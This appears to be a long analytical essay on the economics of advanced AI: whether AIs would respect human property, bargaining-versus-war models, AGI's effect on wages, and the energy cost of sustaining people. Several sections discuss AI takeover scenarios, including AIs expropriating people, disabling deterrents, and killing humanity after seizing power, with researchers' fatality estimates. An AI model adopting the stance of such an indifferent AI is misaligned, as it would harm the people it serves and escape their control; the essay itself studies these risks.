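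If AIs had to judge each other by past behavior, one that had robbed people would look less trustworthy. But AIs could take people's property without perfect coordination if they could agree on a single act and stop there. Many human coalitions, including the Bolsheviks, have coordinated that well.

Assadi also argues that an enormous gap in sophistication need not lead to theft. Amazon has far better software, lawyers and management than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his cart. But the same police and courts protect both the man and Amazon. His cart is also worth very little to Amazon, whereas people hold land and power plants that AIs could use.

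### What a war would leave to bargain over

People might have some protection even if AIs did not fear setting a precedent, because taking people's property by force could destroy part of it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. The winner gets the remaining 80 percent, so each side's expected share from fighting is 40 percent. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

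More generally, let w be the AI's chance of winning and c the share of resources that a war would destroy. The AI expects w(1 − c) from war, and people expect (1 − w)(1 − c). These add up to 1 − c, so the amount left to bargain over is always c. The most people can get without giving the AI a reason to fight is

1 − w(1 − c).

The table applies this to an AI that is almost certain to win.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | AI expects from war | People expect from war | People's share in a peaceful deal |
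|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% to 1.99% |

Every row has a peaceful deal that both sides prefer to war. But in the bottom row, that deal leaves people with less than 2 percent of all resources. That might be plenty in a very rich economy, or it might be too little to keep everyone alive.

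Peace also doesn't guarantee that people keep what they own. Suppose people hold 30 percent of all resources and the bottom row applies. The AI holds 70 percent but expects 98 percent from a war, so it can credibly threaten to fight unless people hand over at least 28 of their 30 percentage points. The bargaining model then predicts that people will avoid war by giving up nearly everything, which is also expropriation.

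People do much better in the middle row than in the bottom row, although they are just as likely to lose. If a war would destroy 20 percent of resources, they might keep up to a fifth of everything. The ability to do damage could therefore protect people even if they could not win. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically destroy things the AI valued if it took over, similar to Russia's "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear weapons even if its leaders were dead. Such a system would be dangerous if it went off by mistake, and a capable AI would try to disable it before attacking.

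The damage people could do is hard to predict. Assadi told Filan that weaker groups often inflict heavy losses on stronger ones, as insurgents do, and that computers are much easier to ruin than land. Filan thought that AIs with very valuable computers would guard them better. Assadi replied that owners have so far spent less and less on protecting each computer, because computers have become cheap to replace. But if computers are cheap to replace, destroying them is also less of a threat.

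### Why a good deal might not last

In the bargaining model, both sides have reason to prefer a deal to war, but they might still fail to reach one. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that disagreement about who would win is especially likely between people and AIs, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each side then expects to get 56 percent of the original resources by fighting, and no division can give both that much.

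Another problem is that AIs would keep getting stronger. Suppose the top row of the table describes people's position today and the bottom row their position in ten years. If people fight now, they can expect 40 percent of each year's resources on average. If they make peace, they get at most 60 percent for ten years and then less than 2 percent. If they value a share of next year's resources at 95 percent of the same share today, fighting is worth 800 percent of one year's resources to them, and the best peace is worth about 505 percent.

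People would then have a reason to attack while they still could, and an AI that understood this would have a reason to attack first. Political scientists call this a *Thucydides Trap*, after the Greek historian's account of how Sparta's fear of a rising Athens led to war. The AI might promise people 60 percent forever, but they would have no reason to believe it would keep its word once it could win easily. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* therefore suggests limiting increases in AI abilities and measuring them more carefully.

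Secure property rights would solve this problem if AIs upheld them even after people became weak. Barnett's and Assadi's arguments could help here. The bargaining model treats all AIs as one party, which can revise the deal whenever it grows stronger. If there were many AIs, and enough of them wanted existing property to stay secure, an AI that demanded people's 28 percent would have to fight other AIs as well as people. It would be less likely to win, and the fight would do more damage. Whether people could rely on the law would then depend on which AIs defended existing property rights and which opposed them.

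### Why peace between countries may be a poor guide

Barnett points out that powerful countries usually trade with weak ones, and that some countries have almost no armed forces yet are not invaded. War normally leaves even the stronger side worse off than trade would. But this is partly because so much of a country's value lies in its people, whom an invader would find hard to control.

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, of which 65 come from people's work and 35 from land, machines and minerals. An invader that drove the people out would get at most 35 a year and lose a trading partner. If AIs did all the work, the invader could bring in copies of its own AIs and produce nearly 100, less the cost of running them. It could also keep trading with the rest of the world. Cheap AI labor would therefore make conquest more profitable, even if armies were no stronger.

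Barnett answered a similar point by noting that if machines were scarce and labor was cheap, a counterattack on factories would be very costly. This gives AIs that own factories a good reason to avoid fighting each other, but it would deter them from attacking people only if people could strike back.

Since trade would do little to deter a far more productive AI, Stuart Armstrong concluded in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* that comparative advantage helps only people who already have protective guarantees. People therefore need secure property rights before trade can help them.

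Today's property rights may depend on people being useful. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, consumers and soldiers. As AIs took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if no AI planned to seize power. A state that got most of its money from taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little reason to represent its citizens. This is a problem for Barnett's expectation that future law will develop out of ours, because the law could change gradually until it no longer protected people.

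Taxes could have the same effect as seizure without breaking any law. Suppose a family owns land that AIs would rent for 40 a year, and the family earns only 3 from its own work. It could pay a land tax of 40 only by renting out or selling the land it lives on. An AI that owned only computers would pay nothing, and would have little reason to see the tax as a precedent for theft.

AIs would need political power to pass such a tax. Salib and Goldstein note that foreigners and foreign companies often hold secure property without being able to vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of doing business with them. People who could offer AIs no such benefits would need enough votes to affect policy. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics as a way to avoid war, but if each copy of an AI had a vote, people could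 soon be a tiny minority. Their best protection might then be to own the same kinds of property as the AIs, so that the AIs could not tax people's property away without also taxing their own.

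## Whether human work would still pay enough to live on

People without enough property to live on would depend on what their work earned. Economists on both sides accept that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, but they disagree about whether doing that work would pay for food and shelter.

### More workers on the same land

Barnett's article for Epoch AI makes the pessimistic case with a standard formula. Let L be the amount of labor in the economy, K its capital (factories, roads and machines), W its land, and A its level of technology. Output is

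Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c,

where a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. Doubling labor, capital and land therefore doubles output, as a second Earth beside this one would. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker adds to output, which is

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c.

Barnett treats AGI as extra labor. If AIs can do every job that people can, running a billion of them affects wages as adding a billion workers would. Because a is less than 1, more labor lowers the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it. If labor and capital both grow n-fold while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c).

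For example, let a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2. Output starts at 100 per person, and one "share" of land is all the land divided by the number of people.

| Change from the start | One worker's wage | Rent on one share of land | Shares of land a wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 100 times the labor | 5 | 200 | 0.025 |
| 100 times the labor and capital | 20 | 796 | 0.025 |
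| The same, with technology 2.5 times better | 50 | 2,000 | 0.025 |

If only labor grows, the wage falls to 10 percent of its old level. Barnett thinks something like this could happen soon after AGI arrives, because chips are easier to multiply than other kinds of capital. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. If capital keeps up with labor, the wage still falls to 40 percent of its old level, because the amount of land stays the same. Technology then has to improve about 2.5-fold to bring the wage back to where it started.

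Even then, a worker's wage can rent only a hundredth as much land as before. Better technology raises wages and rents in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how much land a wage can rent. Technology that let people grow food on less land would help them eat, but Barnett describes a future in which AIs bid up the price of land until a person can't earn enough to buy food.

Barnett doesn't expect this right away, because AIs would also do research, and their discoveries might raise wages for many years. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the shortage of land and energy would pull wages down.

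Adam Smith's floor under wages, which depended on workers becoming scarce, would no longer hold. The lowest sustainable wage would be the cost of powering an AI. Barnett argues that this could be well below what a person needs to live on, even if AI hardware were no more efficient than a human body, because AIs don't get tired or lose concentration.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are personal guesses that can't be derived from the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to let AIs manage companies or governments. We can conclude from the argument about 30,000 years that progress has to slow eventually, but we can conclude little about the next hundred years. How far wages fall also depends heavily on how much production needs land. If c were 0.05 instead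 of 0.2, multiplying labor and capital by 100 would leave the wage at 79 percent of its old level, and a modest improvement in technology would make up the difference.

### What a worker saves in computing

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more hopeful about pay in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The paper also assumes that computers can do all the work people do, but the only scarce resources in its model are human skill and computing.

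AGI means that the computing needed to replicate each kind of work is finite and eventually settles at a fixed level, while the total supply of computing keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are examples. Other work is *supplementary*. People might enjoy more live music, for example, but the economy can grow without it.

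Computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, because a growing economy needs ever more of it and the number of people is limited. When a person does some of this work, the computing that would have done it can be used elsewhere. Suppose it takes 50 units of computing to replicate an hour of a technician's work, and each unit could produce $0.40 of goods elsewhere. The technician's hour is then worth $20. Employers won't pay more than that, because computing could do the same work for $20, and competition between them keeps the wage from settling below it.

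Pay converges to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. People earn the most in whichever of their possible jobs would take the most computing to replicate. If nobody has automated a supplementary job, it pays less than the computing needed to do it would cost, because otherwise automating it would be worthwhile.

In Restrepo's model, total pay never drops below its level before AGI, even in the long run. Restrepo imagines sending a thousandth of the workforce to a zone without AI, where they work as people did before AGI. They would produce a thousandth of what all workers used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose a thousandth of what all workers earn now. If workers now earned less in total than before, the move would raise output. But a competitive economy already arranges its resources to produce as much as possible, so the move can't raise output.

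Some workers can still lose income. A worker whose skills are in demand and can't yet be automated may earn far more than it will eventually cost to replace them. When a new program takes over the last task that only they could do, their pay drops at once to the value of the computing their work saves. If the software arrives early, while computing is scarce, the change is gradual. Pay for a particular skill may fall for a while as computers take over some of its tasks, but total pay keeps rising.

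Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone without AI would have to compete for them. In the earlier table, a group that wanted to return to the old way of working would have to pay 796 for land that used to cost 20. Wages can fall in Barnett's model, while total wages cannot fall in Restrepo's, mainly because Barnett's model includes land.

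Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the total of people's wages and income from land would still rise. Barnett's formula gives the same result. In the table, a worker's wage and one share of rent total 70 at the start and 816 after labor and capital have grown a hundredfold. But nearly all of the 816 is rent, so the result is reassuring only for people who own land and can keep it.

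### The case for well-paid work

The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep good jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, but also points out that automation has not impoverished workers so far. After inflation, the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974. People also do a wider variety of jobs than ever, including some that hardly existed in 1950, such as dance therapy.

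When Noah Smith reposted the 2024 essay in 2026, he stressed that its argument depends on a limit on the amount of AI that doesn't also limit people. That limit could be a shortage of computing power, similar to Salib and Goldstein's case of scarce chips, or a restriction on how much energy and land data centers may use.

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, relies more on prices. Let w be the wage and c the price of a unit of computing. For a task j, let L(j) be what a worker produces and A(j) what a unit of computing produces. An employer uses people when they are cheaper for the same output:

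w/L(j) < c/A(j).

People can lose every job if AI improves at every task while wages and the price of computing stay the same, but Hendrickson argues that these prices will change. As AI gets better, companies want more computing and less labor, so computing becomes more expensive relative to labor until people are again cheaper for some tasks. Starting more copies of an AI also uses more computing, which raises the price of computing further.

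Hendrickson adds that the number of tasks isn't fixed. As an economy grows richer, people divide work more finely and invent new products, and cheaper labor gives them a reason to look for new ways to use it. This is a good answer to the view that machines have a fixed list of jobs to work through.

Rearranging the condition gives the highest wage at which an employer would still choose a person for task j:

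highest wage = c × L(j)/A(j).

This ceiling on pay, which is the same as Restrepo's, is the price of computing multiplied by the amount of computing needed to replace the worker. If AI becomes ten times better at a task and the price of computing also rises tenfold, the ceiling doesn't move. If the price only triples, the ceiling falls by 70 percent. In the second case, people can still find work by accepting lower pay, so Hendrickson's mechanism protects employment much better than pay. Hendrickson raises the worry that wages might fall to subsistence this way, then considers how firms choose between investing in automation and in new tasks for people. New tasks would support wages if they were hard to automate, but a task that exists only because labor has become very cheap can't pay much.

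### How fast the limits are moving

Computing is scarce today, but the supply is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures cover only new chips, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

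In the figures Restrepo uses, a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and the world's computers could perform about 10^21, according to a 2023 estimate. That was equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching 8 billion brains would take between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing capacity. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in 12 to 17 years, between about 2035 and 2040. This assumes that AIs need as many operations as a brain to do the same work, which could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

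At that point AIs would only have doubled the supply of labor. With the exponents used earlier, wages would be 13 percent lower than without AI, assuming that capital had also doubled and technology had not improved. After five more years of growth at the same rate, the supply of labor would be nearly a hundred times what it would be without AI, and wages would be 60 percent lower. To prevent the fall over those five years, technology would have to improve by about 17 percent a year. That is far faster than technology has improved across whole economies in the past, though those economies didn't have billions of AI researchers. So wages could look safe for years while computing was growing very fast, and then fall quickly.

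The trend may not last that long. Epoch AI's guide to AI energy use and related work show that AI already uses tens of gigawatts of power, comparable to New York state's use. A hundredfold increase in computing would need thousands of gigawatts unless chips became more efficient. The same sources show that five of the biggest technology companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Shortages of money or power could therefore slow the growth of AI and support wages for longer.

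A shortage of power alone would not meet Noah Smith's condition, though, because people need energy too. In Noahpinion, Smith says the real economic danger of AI is that data centers might take so much land and energy that too little is left for people. He favors laws to prevent that, but not necessarily a hard cap on data centers. Such laws would provide the limit his argument needs only while governments could enforce them.

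The cost of using AI has also fallen much faster than the supply of chips has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. This cost is close to c/A(j) in Hendrickson's condition, since it depends on both the price of computing and how much computing a task needs. If the computing that replaces a worker costs 100 a day and that cost falls ninefold a year, it will cost about 11 a day after one year and a little over 1 after two. So far, the rising price of computing has not come close to canceling out the improvement in AI, at least for tasks that a language model can do alone. The estimate doesn't cover robots, and many jobs combine tasks AI can do cheaply with others it can't yet do.

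### Work that people want from people

A machine can't replace a worker if customers want the work only because a person does it. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls the results of such work *human-intrinsic* goods. Concertgoers may be paying partly for the human performers, so a robot orchestra that sounded identical would not be a substitute. Such goods challenge Restrepo's model, which assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, even in therapy.

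Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep labor's share of income high. Suppose people get satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human work L according to

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1, so people can live well without human work. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and the supply of human work (L) is fixed while the supply of machines (K) grows. With L fixed at 1, people spend about 9 percent of their money on human work when K = 1, 52 percent when K = 5, and almost 99 percent when K = 10. By then they have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

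This is the best argument that human work could keep a large place in a very rich economy, but Trammell doubts it will happen. People may always want more of some machine-made goods, and other machine-made goods may stay scarce. Time spent watching a human performance is also time away from machine-made entertainment that could be far better in other ways. Trammell therefore expects labor's share of income to fall toward zero. Because a small share of an enormous economy could still be a lot of money, Trammell thinks wages may well rise, though they could also fall to zero. Even if labor's share stayed high, most of the money might go to a few star performers.

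Demand of this kind comes from buyers who care who did the work. One argument made in a discussion with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas on the Dwarkesh Podcast was that people would buy services from each other and goods from machines, but machines would not want a person to make them coffee. Money would flow out of the human economy, and little would come back as payment for human services.

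Suppose people spend 80 percent of their income on each other's services and the rest on machine-made goods. If they receive 100 a year from property, they can support wages of 400, because whoever receives a payment spends 80 percent of it on human services. If the income from property falls to 10, the same habits support wages of only 40. With no income from outside, they couldn't keep buying from the machines. They could still work for each other, but only if they had their own land and energy to live on.

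An indifferent AI might employ musicians to earn money from concertgoers, but only while those people had something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take.

### Lower pay before lost jobs

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, model how people and AIs would divide up work inside companies. They distinguish *competence* (skill at particular tasks) from *coordination* (the ability to work well with others). In the model, companies can run any number of copies of an AI, each at a cost of 1. The results are scenarios, not forecasts.

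The main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Products need both skills, so whichever skill a company has less of holds it back. A specialist of either kind has an overall competence of 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both has 5. A group of people can therefore outperform an AI that is better than the group's average member. This helps explain how AI can do very well in tests without immediately replacing a company's staff.

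People can keep their jobs and still lose most of their pay. When an AI as capable as the average person working alone becomes available, all fourteen people stay employed, but the specialists' wage falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, because AI increases output and lowers the price of what people make. If AI then becomes better than everyone at both coding and writing but no better at coordinating, coordinators earn 0.48 and specialists earn 0.39, over 90 percent less than they originally did. Everyone still has a job because even these wages are above the 0.25 they could get by not working for a company.

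Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment. Similarly, horse prices in the American South collapsed while hardly any farms there had tractors. A low unemployment rate would therefore be poor evidence that human work was keeping its value.

The result depends heavily on what people can get outside the company. In another version of the example, Imas and colleagues raise the value of that alternative from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. As the AIs get better at coordinating, companies that use only AIs eventually become cheaper than companies of people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. People with a better alternative refuse very low wages, so employers replace them sooner. Losing the job is not a disaster for people who really can live on the alternative, but it is for people who turn down the work because the wage wouldn't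 feed them.

The model also shows why some people might be useful to AIs for a while. AIs are still much better at working alone than together. Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said in September 2026 that coordination between AIs accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. A person who helps a group of capable AIs work together could be worth more than another copy of the AI, even if that person is worse at every other task. In the model, however, these coordinators are the first to lose their jobs once AIs can coordinate well enough.

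### What an AI would weigh that an employer does not

A human employer considers whether a worker adds more than their wage, but an AI that could take the resources the worker lives on would compare the worker's output with the resources needed to support them.

This weakens Hendrickson's argument, because a lower wage wouldn't give such an AI a reason to keep people. An employer can keep people worth hiring by paying them less as machines improve, but the resources needed to keep them alive don't shrink when demand for their work falls. Noah Smith's limits on data centers would help more, because they would stop the AI from putting those resources to other uses.

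In Restrepo's model, a worker can earn a wage and still be worth less to an AI than the resources that keep the worker alive. The technician saved 50 units of computing worth 0.4 each, so an employer would willingly pay a wage of 20. Restrepo sometimes treats computing as a bundle that includes energy, so suppose the resources that keep the technician alive could instead supply 200 of those units. An AI that could use those resources itself would gain computing worth 80 and lose the 20 from the technician's work, so it would be 60 better off without the technician.

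If better software then halves the computing needed for every kind of work, the technician saves only 25 units, but each unit produces twice as much, so the wage is still 20. The 200 units are now worth 160, so the AI would be 140 better off without the technician. Progress can therefore more than double what an AI gains by displacing a worker, even when the worker's pay stays the same.

The loss to the AI would also be tiny compared with the whole economy. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. Even at the highest estimate for the brain, 8 billion people would then provide less than one part in 10^26 of the total. Restrepo's title, "We Won't Be Missed," refers to how little the economy would lose if everyone stopped working. A society that owned the computers could let its people retire comfortably, but an indifferent AI would have no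 reason to keep people for their work.

In Barnett's model, whether an AI gains from keeping a worker depends on how much land the worker needs. At the start of the worked example, a worker adds 50 and a share of land yields 20, so an AI would gain from keeping any worker who could live on less than 2.5 shares. After labor and capital have grown a hundredfold, the worker still adds 50 but a share of land yields 2,000, so the worker has to live on less than a fortieth of a share. Better technology doesn't relax this requirement if it makes labor and land more productive in the same proportion. An employer in the last row of the table would still pay the worker 50 and would have no reason to notice how much more the worker's land could yield.

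The model of Imas and colleagues suggests that which people an AI would gain from keeping would depend on their skills. Suppose a person's upkeep costs 0.45 times as much as an AI copy. When AIs are better than everyone at coding and writing but still poor at coordination, the coordinators' work is worth 0.48 on the same scale and the specialists' 0.39. An AI would then gain from keeping both coordinators but would want fewer specialists, although a human employer would go on hiring all fourteen.

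## What it costs to keep people alive

If an AI compared people's work with the resources they live on, the result would depend heavily on how they lived. A human body uses very little energy, a modern society uses far more, and a habitable planet takes up even more.

Writers who agree that machines could replace human work disagree about how much the resources needed to keep people alive would matter to an AI. Some think a rich enough AI would barely notice their use. Others think even a rich AI would take those resources for a small gain.

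### From one body to a habitable planet

A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies use about 800 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site operating in November 2026, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. Human bodies together use about 770 times as much power as that site.

That is still very little compared with the roughly 173,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach Earth, according to IEEE's *Solar energy*. A terawatt is a thousand gigawatts, so people's bodies use power equal to about five millionths of that sunlight.

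But 100 watts is only the energy in a person's food, and growing food takes far more sunlight than the food contains. Farmland covers nearly 4.8 billion hectares, over a third of the world's land, according to FAO, the United Nations food agency. Crops cover 12 percent of all land, and the rest of the farmland is pasture. Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* estimates that land receives about 36,000 terawatts of usable sunlight. If farmland gets an average share, it receives at least 12,000 terawatts, about 15,000 times what people's bodies use.

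People also burn fuel and use electricity. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts, or 2,400 watts a person. Two-thirds of this energy escapes as waste heat, so people could in principle live much as they do now while using less.

The table compares these amounts with the sunlight reaching Earth and with the Sun's total output. NASA puts the intensity of sunlight at Earth's distance at 1,360 watts per square meter, which implies an output of about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The last row stands for keeping Earth habitable, since Earth's climate and nearly all its life depend on sunlight.

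| What people keep | Power per person | Share of sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The energy in their food | 100 watts | 5 parts in a million | 2 parts in a million billion |
| All the energy they use today | 2,400 watts | 1 part in 9,000 | 5 parts in 100 trillion |
| The sunlight on their farmland | 1.5 million watts | 7 percent | 3 parts in 100 billion |
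| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 22 million watts | All of it | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |

Whether a person's work covers their upkeep can depend on how much of their energy use counts as upkeep. Suppose a machine could do someone's job by running at 500 watts for eight hours a day, which uses 4 kilowatt-hours. The person's body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so an AI short of energy would do better to keep the person. But at today's overall rate of energy use, the person takes about 58 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly fourteen times as much as the machine.

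The way of keeping people alive that uses the least energy also leaves them the least freedom. They could live on little more than 100 watts each only if the AI made their food in factories and housed them in shelters, where they would depend on it for everything. People who farm their own land, heat their own homes and travel use much more energy.

This weakens the case for free labor, because the earlier comparison used the same upkeep for free and coerced workers. Suppose an AI could keep a captive alive on 200 watts, leaving aside the cost of guards, while a free person used 2,400. The free person's work would then have to save the AI 2,200 watts more than the captive's. A free-labor gain of 37 percent, the rough estimate for Russian farming, would cover the difference only if the captive's work saved the AI nearly 6,000 watts.

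### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some people who want AI to develop faster argue that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to answer them. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, forming what engineers call a *Dyson sphere*. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. If R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is

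πR²/(4πd²) = R²/(4d²).

With R = 6.4 million meters and d = 150 billion meters, this comes to about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, which is how Yudkowsky got the price in his Oreo example.

Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that does not mean he will. Likewise, an AI that gave no weight to people would close the gap to collect slightly more energy, unless it had some other reason not to. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues similarly in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI would not have to choose between Earth's resources and the much larger ones elsewhere. It could take both, so it would have a reason to use Earth's whenever collecting them yielded more than it used up.

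The $77 is a low estimate. It assumes that the gap follows Earth around its orbit and lets through only the light that Earth receives. If the AI instead left open a band as wide as Earth all the way around, just inside Earth's orbit, it would give up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's output, equivalent to about $7 million of Arnault's money. But Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts would be enough to keep people's bodies running. On the same scale, that would cost less than a twentieth of a cent, but it would not save the planet.

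Yudkowsky also has to assume that some AI would want all of the Sun's energy. He reasons that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This doesn't show that every AI would want more and more energy, but one that did would be enough to darken Earth unless other AIs stopped it.

The comparison with Arnault understates the AI's ability to help. Arnault could give $77 to only about 2 billion of the 8 billion people who might ask. An AI would find only one inhabited planet in our solar system, so it would have enough resources to help everyone who asked, if it were at all inclined to.

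### Tiny reasons to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that keeping people alive could easily be worth giving up so few resources. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes most of them hardly care about. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion, and the same fraction of humanity's income is about $45,000 a year. An AI might therefore spare people even if it cared about them only very slightly.

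An AI that was indifferent to people would need a reason to keep them alive, such as trade or risk. Trade doesn't become a better reason as the AI grows richer. For trade to justify leaving people all the sunlight that reaches Earth, each person's work would have to save the AI 22 million watts, however many stars it had. Every 50 people would have to save it about as much power as the whole New Carlisle data center uses.

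Risk could be a better reason, because a rich AI has more to lose. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount and already has all of the Sun's output except the part that reaches Earth. Taking the rest is a bad bet if doing so adds more than about 1 in 2.2 billion to the AI's chance of losing everything. The danger might come from other AIs or from powerful beings elsewhere that disapprove. Carl Shulman, who agreed with Christiano in the same discussion, mentioned uncertainty about how such beings would respond.

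But small risks can also give an AI a reason not to leave people alone. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. If leaving them alone added even one in a billion to the AI's chance of losing everything, that would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a smaller risk. Christiano thought an advanced AI could make the danger from people negligible for much less than a trillionth of its resources. Shulman thought it could provide several AI police for every human, in which case people might survive under constant guard.

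Soares answered that the post was only about an AI that did not care at all. He also doubted that slight concern would save existing people, because an AI that cared about something like humans might prefer to build improved versions of them. People who protect nature might similarly want to change it, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated how likely these possibilities are in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), assuming that AIs have already seized power against their developers' intentions. He agrees with Soares that everyone would then die if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But he gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small reason, either because they cared or because others would give them something in return. He gives about an 80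 percent chance that a small reason would be enough, so the chance of both is about 70 percent.

Overall, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction. These figures include people killed during the takeover. Slight concern for people would do little to stop an AI that needed to kill them to win. Christiano had likewise put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. These are personal guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

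A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI that cares slightly about people might not spend even a tiny share of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might have to give up a galaxy it would otherwise reach in order to spare Earth, and it might always prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of concern that makes an AI willing to give up a small amount of resources no matter how much else it could do with them. He thinks people often have this kind of concern, since few would kill all the inhabitants of a planet to gain a galaxy.

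In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated only about a 35 percent chance that AIs would themselves care enough about people to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He estimated a 75 percent chance that trade with others would make this worthwhile, provided the AIs cared about such trade and nobody offered more for something else. The trading partners might be aliens, or distant beings that an AI never meets but whose behavior it can predict, though we have no evidence that any such partners exist. They would be trading for people's survival, not their work, so this protection would not depend on free labor.

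### When sparing people is expensive

Greenblatt thinks the main drawback of sparing people would probably be delay for the AI. An AI that avoided wrecking Earth while people lived on it would have to build more slowly. Christiano guessed that the delay would be "more like a month than a year", and Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month.

An AI that waited a month would lose a very small share of the resources it could ever reach, which include distant galaxies that the expansion of the universe is carrying out of range. If those resources shrank evenly to nothing over 10 billion years, the loss would be one part in 120 billion.

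But an impatient AI would lose much more. If it discounted the future at 5 percent a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it expected to gain by about 0.4 percent, which is 4 million times a billionth. Patience made an AI readier to remove people in the earlier examples, but here it helps them, because the delay is a one-time loss.

A short delay could also put an AI behind its competitors. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that factories, machines and other physical capital might double in about a year once AGI arrived. An AI that held back for a month would then have about 6 percent less capital than a rival that did not. Forethought thinks the doubling time might eventually fall to weeks. If it fell to one week, an AI that delayed for four weeks would have a sixteenth as much capital as its rival.

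Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs would lose almost nothing if they all slowed their growth together, but one that slowed down alone could lose a war. This complicates the hope that a variety of AIs would protect people's property for fear that seizing it would set a precedent. If the AIs could not agree to limit their growth, each would have a strong reason to use whatever land and power it could get.

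### Before and after an AI can use the Sun

While AI is confined to Earth, people hold a large part of the resources it could use. AI now runs on tens of gigawatts, and people's whole energy supply is hundreds of times larger. But AI depends on people to run the power stations, mines and chip factories, so it would probably lose more than it gained by seizing the energy supply now. It also could not build enough equipment to use all the world's farmland.

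That would change once machines could run and expand industry by themselves. Solar panels covering the world's farmland at 20% efficiency would supply about 2,400 terawatts, more than 120 times current human energy use. An AI could build in deserts or at sea first, but if its industry kept doubling, it would soon have a use for the farmland too. When tractors replaced horses, farmers had a similar reason to put the land that had grown horse feed to other uses.

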